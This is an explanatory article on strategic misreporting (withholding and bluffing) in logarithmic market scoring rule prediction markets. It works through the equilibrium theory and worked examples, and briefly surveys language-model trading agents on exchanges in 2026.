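# Strategic misreporting by AI agents in automated prediction markets

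## How does an automated prediction market pay its traders?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payoff depends on a future event. A typical contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a trader who gives the event a 70 per cent chance expects to gain on average by buying below 70 cents or selling above it. People who know something about the event push the price toward what they believe, and onlookers read the price as a probability. Universities and companies have run such markets on elections, launch dates and sales. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, reports that internal markets at Hewlett-Packard beat the official forecast of printer sales in six of eight cases.

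The price is useful only if traders push it toward what they believe. A trader can sometimes earn more by waiting to trade, or by pushing the price the wrong way and profiting once others have followed. Economists and computer scientists have studied this behaviour, called strategic misreporting, for about two decades. It now concerns software too, because programs built on large language models hold accounts on the biggest prediction exchanges. Whether misreporting is profitable depends on the market's exact payment rules.

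Most prediction markets work like stock exchanges, matching buyers with sellers and taking no side in the bet. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, explain that when few people want to bet, a lone expert finds nobody to trade with, so the expert's knowledge never affects the price. Worse, one trader's gain is another's loss, so a rational trader who receives an offer should wonder what the other side knows. According to the no-trade theorem, this suspicion stops rational traders from trading at all.

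An automated market maker avoids both difficulties. It is a program that always quotes a price, trades with anyone who accepts it, and adjusts the price as it buys and sells. The program usually loses money, which the operator who funds it treats as the cost of a forecast.

### The logarithmic market scoring rule

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, built the market maker that most of the theory uses out of an older device for questioning a single expert. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula for probability forecasts under which reporting one's true belief gives the highest expected payment. In the logarithmic version the expert states a probability for every outcome and receives b ln(r), where r is the probability the expert gave to the outcome that occurs, ln is the natural logarithm, and b is a positive number that sets the stakes. (Since the logarithm of a probability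 is never positive, operators usually add a constant.)

With several experts the operator gets several different forecasts and no good way to merge them. Hanson's market scoring rule makes the experts share one forecast. The market publishes a current forecast, any trader may replace it at any time, and the trader's payment is the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. With the logarithmic score this becomes the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR, and the payment is

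b ln(new) − b ln(old)

where "new" and "old" are the probabilities of the outcome that occurs. A trader who raised that probability receives money, and a trader who lowered it pays. Traders must therefore show beforehand that they can cover their worst case.

For example, a trader might move the probability of Yes from 0.50 to 0.75 in a market on a Yes/No question with b = 100. If the answer is Yes, the trader gains 100 ln(0.75/0.50), or 40.5 dollars. If it is No, the trader loses 69.3 dollars, because the move lowered the probability of No from 0.50 to 0.25. A trader who believes the probability of Yes is 0.75 therefore expects to gain 0.75 × 40.5 − 0.25 × 69.3, or about 13.1 dollars.

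Nothing here looks like buying and selling yet. Chen and Pennock describe an equivalent form that does, and that is easier to run. The market maker sells two kinds of share, one paying a dollar on Yes and the other a dollar on No. Write Y and N for the number of each that traders hold. The market maker keeps a running total of all the money traders have paid in, up to a constant, through a cost function:

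C = b ln(exp(Y/b) + exp(N/b))

A trader who changes the holdings pays the new value of C minus the old one. The price of a Yes share at any moment is the rate at which C rises as Y rises:

price of Yes = exp(Y/b) / (exp(Y/b) + exp(N/b))

The No price has the same form, and the two always add up to one.

In the example, both holdings start at zero, so C equals 100 ln 2, or 69.3. To raise the Yes price to 0.75, the trader has to buy 100 ln 3 shares, about 109.9, which raises C to 100 ln 4, or 138.6. The trader pays the difference, 69.3 dollars. If the outcome is Yes, the shares pay 109.9 dollars, for a profit of 40.5 dollars, and if it is No, they pay nothing and the trader loses the 69.3 dollars. This profit and loss are the same as before.

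The agreement is no accident of the example. Agrawal, Delage and colleagues (2009), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design*, set out the equations that link the two forms, and for the LMSR the link takes one line. Take the logarithm of the price formula and multiply by b:

b ln(price of Yes) = Y − C

When a trade moves the price of Yes from old to new, the trader's profit if Yes occurs is b ln(new) − b ln(old), which equals the number of Yes shares bought minus the money paid for them. The same formula with the prices of No gives the trader's profit if No occurs.

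The operator's loss is easy to calculate from the score form. Suppose a second trader later moves the price from 0.75 to 0.90 and the answer is Yes. That trader gains 18.2 dollars, and the two together gain 58.8, exactly what one trader would have gained by moving the price from 0.50 to 0.90 alone. The steps in between cancel, so the operator's total loss depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many people trade. The loss is largest when the final forecast gives the true outcome probability 1. If the market has n outcomes and opens with equal probabilities, the operator can lose at most b ln n, which is 69.3 dollars here. If the opening forecast gives some outcome a probability below 1/n, the operator can lose more than that when that outcome occurs. Even so, *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that operators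 minimise their expected loss by opening at their honest beliefs.

The liquidity parameter b therefore both caps the loss and sets how much money it takes to move the price. The purchase of 110 shares that took the price to 0.75 would take it only to 0.53 with b = 1,000, but to 0.99998 with b = 10. Chen and Pennock call the choice of b "more art than science".

### Why a single trade is best made honestly

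Consider a trader who will trade once, wants only to maximise expected money from the market, and has enough cash. Let q be the trader's belief (a probability qᵢ for each outcome i), r the forecast the trader enters, and p the forecast already there. The expected payment is

b Σ qᵢ ln rᵢ − b Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ

The trader cannot change p, so only the first sum matters. Now compare the honest entry, r = q, with any other. The honest entry earns more by

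b Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / rᵢ)

The sum in this expression is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of r from q, a standard measure of how poor a substitute r is for q. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, because ln t is at most t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Therefore Σ qᵢ ln(rᵢ/qᵢ) is at most Σ qᵢ(rᵢ/qᵢ − 1) = Σ rᵢ − Σ qᵢ = 0, since both sets of probabilities add up to one. Inverting the fraction inside the logarithm changes the sign of the sum and gives the divergence, which therefore cannot be negative. Any misreport in a single trade costs the trader b times the divergence.

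The table applies this to a trader who believes the probability is 0.75 and sees a price of 0.50, again with b = 100 and all amounts in dollars.

| Price after the trade | Profit if Yes | Profit if No | Expected profit | Cost of misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (honest) | +40.5 | −69.3 | +13.1 | 0 |
| 0.60 (part of the way) | +18.2 | −22.3 | +8.1 | 5.0 |
| 0.40 (the wrong way) | −22.3 | +18.2 | −12.2 | 25.3 |

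The proof shows that honesty pays best, but only large lies cost the trader much. Entering 0.74 instead of 0.75 costs this trader less than three cents, because for small errors the divergence grows with the square of the error.

Agrawal and colleagues' proof explains the same result in terms of buying shares. The market maker charges the current price for each small part of a purchase, and the price rises as the purchase proceeds. A trader who believes the probability is 0.75 expects to profit from every part bought below that price, so the trader keeps buying until the price reaches 0.75. This incentive depends on how the market maker charges. If it instead charged the final price for all 110 shares, the trader would pay 82.4 dollars for shares with an expected value of 82.4 dollars, make no profit on average, and prefer to stop earlier.

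The assumption about cash matters because a trader with too little money may be unable to move the price all the way to its belief. Fortnow and Sami (2012), in *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules*, study traders with a fixed budget, who may not enter a forecast unless they can cover its worst-case loss. In the example, a trader with 22.3 dollars who believes 0.75 can move the price no further than 0.60. With two outcomes, such a trader moves straight toward its belief until the money runs out. With three or more, Fortnow and Sami prove that no market scoring rule satisfying mild smoothness conditions guarantees that a trader will move straight toward its belief, and that traders with different beliefs can end up making the same report. A price that stops short of a trader's belief is therefore weak evidence of concealment. The trader may have run out of money, or it may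 dislike risk and so stop before the expected profit peaks.

### Withholding, bluffing and the reasons for them

In a note to the 2003 paper, Hanson acknowledges the larger gap in the argument. The analysis leaves out how one report may influence what others report later, so it also leaves out the profit a trader could make by reporting again after them. The proof covers a myopic trader, one who maximises the expected payoff of the current trade and ignores later ones. A trader who expects to return also has to consider how the current report could affect profits from later trades.

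*Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*, by Chen, Reeves and colleagues, introduced the terms for the resulting behaviour. Truthful trading means moving the price to one's actual belief at the first opportunity. Withholding, or strategic reticence, means delaying a trade or moving the price only part of the way, to keep information private. Bluffing means trading against one's own information to mislead others and profit from correcting the price later. Strategic misreporting covers withholding, bluffing and any other deliberate move of the price away from one's belief. These terms all depend on the trader's intent as well as the price, so they are easier to apply to a model, where the analyst specifies what each trader knows, than to a record of trades.

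A trader may misreport for any of three reasons. One is to profit later from the market itself. The trader in the table gives up 25.3 dollars by pushing the price to 0.40, but might recover more than that if others follow and leave a larger error to correct. A trader who cannot trade again does not have this motive.

A trader can also gain from the market price itself. Suppose someone promises the same trader a one-dollar bonus if the market closes at 0.80 or above. Entering 0.80 instead of 0.75 lowers the trader's expected market profit by 74 cents, so if no one trades afterwards, that single trade earns the bonus and leaves the trader 26 cents better off on average.

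The remaining motive is influence on a decision. If a company will cancel a product once the probability of an on-time launch falls below 0.40, an engineer who wants it cancelled has a reason to sell whatever the engineer believes about the launch. (A market set up to guide a choice in this way is a decision market, and its payments raise problems of their own.)

A bonus tied to the price and a stake in the decision are both outside incentives. These are gains that depend on the price, or on what others do because of it, but come from outside the market. A remedy for bluffing to make a later profit in the market may not address them. For example, limiting each trader to one trade would remove the reason to bluff for later profit but would not change outside incentives.

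Whether a bluff works depends on how other traders interpret it, which depends on how often they expect bluffs. Theorists analyze this circular dependence using the perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Suppose Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again, and each has a signal, a private piece of information about the event. Alice needs a plan for what to do after each signal and each price. Bob needs a plan too, along with a belief about what Alice's first trade reveals. The plans and beliefs form an equilibrium if neither trader could do better at any point by changing plan, given their beliefs at that point, and if the beliefs follow from the plans by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

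The second condition requires Bob to account for the possibility that Alice is bluffing. If Alice's plan has her bluff a third of the time, Bob discounts her moves by the right amount, and the plan must still be worthwhile for her. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what Bob should believe after a move that Alice's plan never includes, so the analyst must specify that belief. Truthful trading is an equilibrium if honesty is each trader's best plan when the others are honest and everyone expects them to be. Whether this holds depends on how the traders' signals are related.

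An equilibrium describes traders who reason without error. It need not describe any particular person or program.

### AI traders and their venues in 2026

AI traders include reinforcement-learning agents and language-model agents. A reinforcement-learning agent learns a trading strategy by trial and error from the rewards it receives, typically over many rounds in a simulated market. A language-model agent trades by repeatedly prompting a large language model for decisions. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026), for example, tests trading programs on replayed market data. Every five minutes, its software gives the model the agent's cash, its positions, the current quotes and the time left, and the model returns either orders or nothing.

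An agent of this kind has no memory of its own from one step to the next, which makes bluffing harder because a bluff requires a plan that lasts over several steps. Some designs supply that memory. For example, in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) ran experimental LMSR markets in which language models could leave private messages for their own later turns.

Language models also trade with real money. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six of them live accounts of 10,000 dollars each on the exchange Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. For the final month, the models also traded on a rival exchange, Polymarket. No human could override a trade. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) reports that all six lost money on Kalshi, between 16 and 31 per cent. It also describes an agent with a different design that trades on a live Polymarket account. A language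 model makes the forecast, and ordinary code that the model cannot override chooses the trades and their size. If such an agent moves the price only halfway to its forecast, the most likely explanation is a cautious sizing rule.

Retail customers have AI agents too. According to Galanis, the brokerage Robinhood announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own agents to their accounts. In September the investing app Public began offering agents that trade Kalshi contracts. Grigera Naón (2026) explains in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* that Public's software turns a customer's request into fixed rules, which the customer approves, and that the agent cannot trade outside those rules. The AI uses judgement when it drafts the rules, and after that the agent only executes them.

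Public records make it hard to tell how much of the trading on the large exchanges comes from AI. Anyone can view Polymarket's trades, but they identify accounts only as wallets. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026), which draws on 588 million trades by 2.48 million wallets, cautions that a person may hold several wallets or share one with others.

Kalshi and Polymarket are large exchanges whose combined trading doubled between May and July 2026, mostly on sports (Radde 2026, *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July*). Both use order books, lists of standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices, rather than the mechanism described in this section. A trade happens when somebody accepts an offer. In *Prediction Arena*, the live models' orders often failed because nobody would trade at the price the model had set, whereas an LMSR market maker accepts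 any trade the trader can pay for. Order-book exchanges may also charge fees. Arora and Malpani put Kalshi's fee for accepting an offer at 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract, enough to make a small price correction unprofitable.

Automated market makers are used elsewhere. Chen and Pennock list Microsoft, Yahoo! and the forecasting firms Inkling Markets and Consensus Point among the companies that used the LMSR around 2010, mostly for internal and play-money markets. Formulas closely related to the market scoring rule now price trades between digital currencies. Galanis argues that the LMSR is also convenient for experiments on language models because the model can trade immediately, without waiting for an order to fill.

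The difference in venue limits how far the theory applies to the exchanges where AI agents now risk money. A trader who accepts standing offers on an order book is a little like the LMSR trader, since each offer fills at its own price and the trader expects to profit by taking every one that looks cheap. But the offers can run out well before the price reaches the trader's belief, and a trader who posts an offer has an incentive to ask for more than the contract seems worth. Chen and Pennock cite work on such markets in which the only trader with some piece of information reveals it gradually, because that earns more than revealing it at once.

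## When is it best to trade honestly at once?

The proof that honest trading is best for someone who trades only once does not cover a trader who trades more than once. In the smallest market with such a trader, Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again, and both have their signals from the start.

Whether Alice gains by misleading Bob with her first price depends on how their signals are related. The best-understood case is conditional independence, which means that once you know the outcome, one signal doesn't help you guess the other. Two noisy tests of the same fact have this property if their errors are unrelated. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a market on whether a manufacturer used good or poor materials in a batch of products. A product breaks in its first month with probability 0.01 if the materials are good and 0.1 if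 they are poor, and each customer knows only whether their own product broke.

Conditionally independent signals are still correlated while nobody knows the outcome. For example, one breakage is evidence of poor materials, so it makes other breakages more likely. The paper proves that all such signals are correlated in this way if they carry any information, and the advantage of honesty depends on this correlation.

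Truthful trading is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in an LMSR market whose traders have conditionally independent signals. Chen and colleagues proved this in 2007 for any finite number of traders and rounds. The 2009 paper showed that there is essentially no other equilibrium and extended the result to markets with no fixed last round.

### From a misleading price to a choice of turns

Suppose an event has a 50:50 chance of happening, and there are two conditionally independent signals about it, each right 80 per cent of the time. The market opens at 0.50 with b = 100. Alice's signal points to Yes, so she puts the probability of Yes at 0.80.

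The proof works backward from the last trades. Neither Alice's last trade nor Bob's only trade can affect the trader's later profits, so both trade honestly at those points. If Bob expects Alice to be honest, he takes her price as her belief and adds his own signal. Because their signals are conditionally independent, he needs only her price and not the details of her signal. Suppose her price is 0.80, which means odds of 4 to 1. If a Yes signal is four times as likely when the answer is Yes as when it is No, Bob's Yes signal raises the odds to 16 to 1, or a price of about 0.94. A No signal brings the price back to 0.50. In both cases the price now reflects both signals, so Alice has no more information to add.

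Now suppose Alice first enters some other price, r. LMSR payments for consecutive moves add up, so a stop at r on the way to 0.80 would not change what honesty earns her. The two plans then look like this:

- Honest: Alice moves the price to r and straight on to 0.80, and then Bob trades.
- Dishonest: Alice moves the price to r, Bob trades, and then Alice moves it to her final belief.

The opening move to r is the same in both strategies, so it cancels when their profits are compared. The only remaining difference is whether the trader makes the next trade, when the market is at r, or waits until Bob has traded. Misreporting is therefore more profitable than trading honestly at once only if trading after Bob is more profitable than trading before him.

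To compare the two, write W for the outcome, a for Alice's signal, B for Bob's, and r also for the signal that her price imitates. (If no real signal would produce that price, an imaginary one will do.) Averaging over W and B, given what Alice knows, she expects

before Bob: b × average of ln[P(W|a) / P(W|r)]

after Bob: b × average of ln[P(W|a,B) / P(W|r,B)]

By Bayes' rule and conditional independence, P(W|a,B) equals P(B|W) P(W|a) / P(B|a), and the same holds with r in place of a. When one expression is divided by the other, P(B|W) drops out, because Bob's signal depends on the outcome and on nothing else that Alice knows. The advantage of going first is then

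b Σ P(B|a) ln[P(B|a) / P(B|r)]

This is b times a Kullback-Leibler divergence, so it is never negative. The divergence is between Alice's real forecast of Bob's signal and the forecast she would make if her pretended signal were real. With her Yes, Alice gives Bob a 68 per cent chance of a Yes (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If she really had the No she pretends to have, she would give him only 32 per cent. Bob is therefore likely to have evidence against her lie, and he will then be paid for reversing part of its effect on the price.

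The table gives Alice's expected profits in dollars when her signal is Yes and Bob expects honesty.

| Alice's first price | First trade | Last trade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (honest) | +19.3 | 0 | +19.3 |
| 0.65 (part of the way) | +13.9 | +3.7 | +17.6 |
| 0.50 (no trade) | 0 | +12.6 | +12.6 |
| 0.20 (bluff) | −63.9 | +56.0 | −7.9 |
| 0.95 (exaggeration) | +5.3 | 0 | +5.3 |

Alice earns 56 dollars by correcting the price after her bluff, but the bluff costs her more than that to set up. The last row depends on an assumption about how Bob interprets a price that none of Alice's signals could justify. In the equilibrium that Chen and colleagues construct, he treats any price above 0.80 as 0.80, so an exaggeration doesn't mislead him and he earns the profit from correcting the price.

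### More traders, more rounds, other equilibria

With more traders, the argument works backward from the end of the market. Everyone who trades between a given trader's last two trades is equivalent to one composite Bob who holds all their signals. Bob's combined signal is still conditionally independent of that trader's, so this is the three-trade game again, and the earlier of the two trades should be honest. Repeating this step shows that each trader should be honest at the first opportunity. If the number of rounds is unlimited, honest traders still reveal everything in their first trades, and a trader considering a bluff and a later return faces the same three-trade comparison.

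A further argument by Chen and colleagues rules out a second equilibrium, in which Alice sometimes bluffs and Bob allows for it, if signals always change their holder's belief and different signals change it differently. In any equilibrium of the three-trade game, the final price reflects both signals, so Alice's and Bob's expected profits add up to a fixed sum. Alice therefore does best when Bob's expected profit is as small as possible. His expected profit grows with how uncertain his signal remains to someone who has seen only Alice's price, and she reduces that uncertainty as far as she can by setting an honest price. Any other plan would raise Bob's expected profit at her expense, so she could gain by switching to honesty, because an honest first trade has the same expected profit however Bob interprets it.

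With more than two traders, the uniqueness result needs a small qualification, which *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) provides. Suppose the order of trading is Ann, Ben, Ann, Ben, Cal. If Ann is honest at the start, Ben loses nothing by waiting for his second turn, because only Ann trades in between and she has nothing new to reveal. In every equilibrium, however, each trader reveals all their information before the next newcomer's first turn.

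### The identity behind the result

A short formula explains why going first is better here and shows what could reverse it. It uses mutual information, a measure of how much two uncertain quantities reveal about each other:

I(X;Y) = Σ P(x,y) ln[P(x,y) / (P(x) P(y))]

The sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero if X and Y are independent and positive otherwise, and swapping X and Y does not change it. The conditional version, I(X;Y|Z), is calculated the same way for each value of Z and then averaged.

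*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) shows that the LMSR pays traders, on average, in proportion to the information about the outcome W that their signals add to the price. A trader who uses a signal A to move the price from P(W) to P(W|A) receives b ln[P(W|A) / P(W)]. The fraction equals P(A,W) / (P(A) P(W)), so the average payment is b I(A;W), where I(A;W) is the mutual information between A and W. If the price already reflects Bob's signal B, the average payment is b I(A;W|B).

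What A reveals about W and B together can be counted in either order, starting with W or starting with B:

I(A;W) + I(A;B|W) = I(A;B) + I(A;W|B)

Rearranging gives Alice's expected gain from going second instead of first:

b[I(A;W|B) − I(A;W)] = b[I(A;B|W) − I(A;B)]

I(A;B) measures the information that Alice's and Bob's signals share, which Bob reveals if he trades first. I(A;B|W) measures how much the signals still depend on each other once the outcome W is fixed. If the signals are conditionally independent given W, this second term is zero, so waiting reduces Alice's expected profit by b I(A;B) and can never increase it.

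In the example, Alice's signal is worth 0.278 bits if she trades first. (A bit is the information in one fair coin flip. With b = 100, the market pays 100 ln 2, or 69.3 dollars, per bit.) Her signal and Bob's agree 68 per cent of the time, so they overlap by 0.096 bits, and hers is worth only 0.182 bits if she trades second. The table gives these two values in dollars, as 19.3 for trading first and 12.6 for trading second. The 12.6 is an average. If Bob has moved the price to 0.80, there is a 68 per cent chance that Alice's signal agrees with his, in which case she will move the price to 0.94 and expect to earn 8.1 dollars. Otherwise she will move it back to 0.50 and expect to earn 22.3 dollars.

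Alice might also split her information, giving a hint in the first trade and the rest in the last. Kong and Schoenebeck's version of the proof covers this, including deliberately noisy hints. Whatever she holds back still overlaps with Bob's signal, so it loses value when he trades, and her two payments cannot total more than b I(A;W). Their proof covers concealing information but not lying about it, so the earlier argument is still needed for outright bluffs.

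### Substitutes and complements

Conditional independence is enough to make it best to trade honestly at once, but it is not necessary. Chen and Waggoner found the exact condition through an analogy with ordinary goods. Signals are informational substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already knows more of the others, and complements if each is worth more. For a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together, and knowing only one of them is little help in predicting it.

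In a market, the condition must also hold for parts of signals, because a trader may reveal only part of what they know. Suppose Alice and Bob both know the answer to one question, and each holds one of two digits that together answer a second question. Alice wants to announce the shared answer before Bob does, but withhold her digit until she has seen his. Chen and Waggoner therefore define strong substitutes, for which the value of one signal falls with any additional information about the others, even a randomised hint.

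If signals are strict, strong substitutes, and traders can tell from an honest price which signals lie behind it, then traders reveal their information as early as possible in every equilibrium, whoever they are and in whatever order they trade. If signals are not strong substitutes, there is some order of trading for which no perfect Bayesian equilibrium has all traders do this. In that case, some hint leaves Bob with less to gain than full disclosure would, and Alice prefers to give the hint because she and Bob are again dividing a fixed sum. If signals are strict, strong complements, all traders wait as long as they can. Signals that are independent before the outcome is known, such as separate coin flips that jointly decide it, are complements under the LMSR.

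Substitutability also depends on the scoring rule. Conditionally independent signals are always strong substitutes under the logarithmic rule, but Chen and Waggoner show that they need not be under the quadratic rule, which penalises the square of a forecast's error. In their example, the event has a prior probability of 0.9 and each signal is right 80 per cent of the time. One negative signal lowers the probability to 0.69 and a second lowers it to 0.36, and the quadratic rule rewards the second, larger step more. Going first raises the expected score by 0.030 and going second raises it by 0.038, so even a trader who can trade only once would rather wait. The theorem for conditionally independent signals therefore no longer applies if a market operator replaces the logarithmic rule with the quadratic one.

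Traders who rely on a common source, such as one news report or one language model, share its errors, so their signals are not conditionally independent. That alone does not make concealment profitable. In an example from Chen and colleagues' 2007 paper, traders bet on whether two fair coins both landed heads. Alice has seen one coin, and Bob has either seen the same coin or seen nothing, with equal probability. Alice's signal is worth 0.311 bits if she trades first and half that if she trades second, so she should reveal it at once.

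*Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) examines how correlation between traders' errors affects the case for trading honestly at once when signals follow a normal distribution. Under the logarithmic rule, immediate honesty is best if the correlation is weak, but not if it is strong enough in either direction. Under the quadratic rule, it is never best for a trader who predicts repeatedly. In Ban's most extreme case, every signal misses the true value by the same amount, above or below at random, so anyone who sees one of each can average them to get the answer. In that case, an expert who will receive a second signal after the public has received one should withhold the first.

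The theory is incomplete for signals that are neither substitutes nor complements. According to *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020), it is unclear how results for the three-trade game extend to longer markets with such signals, and adding even one more trade by Bob could require new methods.

### What the theorem assumes

The traders in these models are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected money, and they never run short of cash. Otherwise, Alice might not move the price all the way to her belief even when trading honestly, and Bob would underestimate what she knows.

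They also share a common prior, meaning that before receiving signals they all assign the same probabilities to every combination of outcome and signals, and each knows that the others do. Bob relies on this assumption when he interprets Alice's price. If Alice had started from 0.30 instead of 0.50, her price of 0.80 would mean that her signal favoured Yes by more than nine to one, but Bob, assuming 0.50, would infer four to one.

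In these models, the order of trading is fixed in advance and known to everyone. In most real markets, traders choose when to trade, a case that *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* (Gao, Zhang and Chen, 2013) leaves to future work. According to the paper, a laboratory experiment supported the theory when participants knew the order. The models also give every trader a signal before trading opens, whereas a program that follows the news keeps receiving new ones.

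Finally, the example assumes that traders gain only from their trades. Alice loses 6.6 dollars on average by staying silent in the first round, or 27 by bluffing, and these losses are her only reason to be honest. She would gain by staying silent or bluffing if an outside incentive to do so were worth more than the loss.

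## When does it pay to hide information or bet against it?

In an LMSR market a lie costs nothing until somebody else trades. Payments for consecutive moves add up, so if Alice moves the price from 0.50 to 0.40 and then straight back, she earns exactly zero whatever the answer. Any profit from the lie has to come from another trader's response. (On an order-book exchange the round trip would cost fees, plus the gap between buying and selling prices.)

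Now let Bob trade in between. Alice moves the price from p to r, Bob moves it from r to s, and Alice then moves it from s to q, where each letter stands for the probability that the price gives to the outcome that occurs. She receives

b ln(r/p) + b ln(q/s) = b ln(q/p) − b ln(s/r)

The last term is Bob's payment, so Alice earns what a direct move from p to q would have paid, minus whatever Bob earns. If her last price reflects both their signals, q doesn't depend on her first price, so a misleading first price can help her only by lowering Bob's earnings. When the signals are conditionally independent, a misleading price raises Bob's earnings on average, because he is likely to hold evidence against it. When the signals are conditionally dependent, it can lower his earnings, sometimes far below zero.

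Alice also has to trade again to profit from hiding her information, since a trader who trades only once in an LMSR market has no reason to hide anything. This isn't true of every automated market. Chen and colleagues' 2007 paper also studies David Pennock's dynamic parimutuel market, where the winners share the pot and each winning share pays less as later traders buy more of them. In that market, a trader who is 80 per cent sure of Yes and knows that a perfectly informed trader comes next moves the market's probability from 0.50 only to 0.64. A trader who is less than about 71 per cent sure does not trade at all.

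### Signals that jointly determine the event

Conditionally independent signals suit a question whose answer already exists, such as whether a factory used poor materials, because each signal is then an effect of the answer. In other cases, the signals together determine the answer, as in Chen and colleagues' example of an election in which each voter knows one vote. Gao and colleagues compare such signals to pieces of a jigsaw puzzle. If one trader's signal gives no clue to another's, the signals are independent before anyone knows the outcome, but become dependent once it is known.

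The smallest case has two fair coins, and the market resolves Yes only if both land heads. Alice sees one coin and Bob sees the other. The market opens at 0.25, the correct probability for someone who has seen neither coin.

If Alice trades first and honestly, she moves the price to 0.50 after heads and to 0 after tails. With b = 100, she expects to earn 14.4 dollars after heads and 28.8 after tails, an average of 21.6 dollars, or 0.311 bits. If she instead stays silent and Bob reads her silence as no information, he moves the price to 0.50 or 0 according to his own coin. If he moves it to 0, she earns nothing. If he moves it to 0.50, she knows both coins and therefore the answer, and she earns 69.3 dollars by moving the price to 1 or 0. Bob moves the price to 0.50 half the time, so Alice expects to earn 34.7 dollars by waiting, or 0.5 bits, whichever side her coin shows.

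Waiting costs Alice nothing here because Bob's trade reveals nothing about her coin. It also gives her the information that makes her own coin decisive. The general proof by Chen and colleagues rests on the same two facts. Write D(x, y) for the Kullback-Leibler divergence of price y from belief x, so that a trader with belief x expects b D(x, y) from moving the price from y to x. For a signal a, Alice expects

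before Bob: b D(P(W|a), P(W))

after Bob: b × average of D(P(W|a,B), P(W|B))

where the average runs over Bob's possible signals B. Since the signals are independent, Alice's signal does not change the chances of Bob's. The beliefs P(W|a,B) therefore average to P(W|a), and the prices P(W|B) average to P(W). The divergence between two averages is never larger than the average of the divergences, because the divergence is a convex function. So trading second is at least as good, and it is strictly better if each signal always affects the final probability.

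The same inequality shows why honesty cannot be an equilibrium. Suppose Bob trusts Alice, and she moves the price to what some other signal, c, would justify. The lie costs her b D(P(W|a), P(W|c)) compared with an honest first trade. After Bob has added his signal to the false one, she expects to recover b times the average of D(P(W|a,B), P(W|c,B)), which is at least as much. With the two coins, the gain has no limit. Alice has tails and pretends to have heads, Bob has heads and moves the price to 1, and Alice moves it to 0 and collects an infinite payment at Bob's expense. (A market that makes traders cover their worst case would stop Bob short of 1.)

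According to Chen and colleagues, a 2007 workshop paper by Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami independently showed that honest trading is not in general an equilibrium for two traders with independent signals in a market with no last round. The two groups' later joint paper extends the result to any finite number of traders and rounds, provided that at least one trader trades more than once and that every signal always matters.

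### Waiting for rivals to finish

Gao and colleagues showed in 2013 what rational traders with independent signals would do instead of reporting honestly. In every equilibrium of the three-trade game, Alice sets her first price at the event's prior probability, which means she doesn't trade on that turn if the market opens at that price.

In the proof, Alice again wants to minimize Bob's expected profit. Suppose her plan contains two possible first prices, each more likely after some of her signals than after others. By convexity, merging the two into a price between them lowers Bob's expected profit. Her best plan is therefore to set the same first price whatever her signal, so Bob learns nothing from it. That price must equal the prior probability, because otherwise Bob could profit by moving it back to the prior.

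To show that this is an equilibrium, Gao and colleagues also had to specify how Bob would respond to any other price. In their construction he multiplies the odds he finds by the factor by which his own signal would have changed the prior odds, within the limits of what Alice's possible signals could justify. In the coin market, heads would take Bob from odds of 1 to 3 to even odds, so he triples the odds. If Alice's first price is r, her expected profit with either coin is then

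100 × (½ ln[(1 − r)(1 + 2r)] − ln 0.75)

This is highest at r = 0.25, where it equals 34.7 dollars. It is 28.8 dollars at r = 0.50, which is the honest price after heads and a bluff after tails. So silence is an equilibrium in the coin market too.

The coin example illustrates the incentive, but the general theorem does not apply to it. Gao and colleagues assume a distinguishability condition, under which every signal changes the probability of Yes whatever is known about the other signals, and different signals always lead to different probabilities. The coin example does not meet this condition, because once one coin is known to show tails, the other coin does not affect the probability of Yes.

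With more traders, the theorem orders them by when they take their last turn. In every equilibrium, each trader reveals nothing until the trader before them in this order has finished, and then reveals everything by their own last turn. Suppose the turns go Ann, Ben, Cal, Ann, Ben, Cal. Ben stays silent until the fifth turn and Cal until the sixth. Ann can reveal her signal at once or wait until the fourth turn, and it makes no difference to her because nobody else will reveal anything before then. If she waits, which is the worst case for anyone reading the price, the first three turns produce no information.

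Gao and colleagues expect that traders who could choose when to trade would all wait until the number of turns left equaled the number of traders. What happened next would depend on how the market handled simultaneous orders.

### A bluff that Bob expects

Nobody bluffs in these equilibria because staying silent earns more. Chen and colleagues build an equilibrium with bluffing by removing the option to stay silent. They use the coin market again, but Alice must make her first trade either honestly or as if her coin were heads.

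If Bob always trusted her, she would always pretend. If he ignored her, pretending after tails would lose money. In equilibrium she pretends just often enough that Bob's caution makes the two plans equally good. When each coin lands heads with probability h, she adopts the pretending plan with probability

h / ((1 − h) × ((1 − h)^(−1/h) − 1))

For fair coins this is one third, so Alice moves the price to 0.50 whenever she has heads and a third of the time when she has tails. If Bob has heads and sees 0.50, he works out that Alice's coin is heads with probability 3/4 and moves the price to 0.75 instead of 1. If he has tails, he moves it to 0. The table gives Alice's expected profits in dollars, again with b = 100.

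| Alice's coin | First price | First trade | Last trade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.50 (honest) | +14.4 | +14.4 | +28.8 |
| Tails | 0 (honest) | +28.8 | 0 | +28.8 |
| Tails | 0.50 (bluff) | −40.5 | +69.3 | +28.8 |

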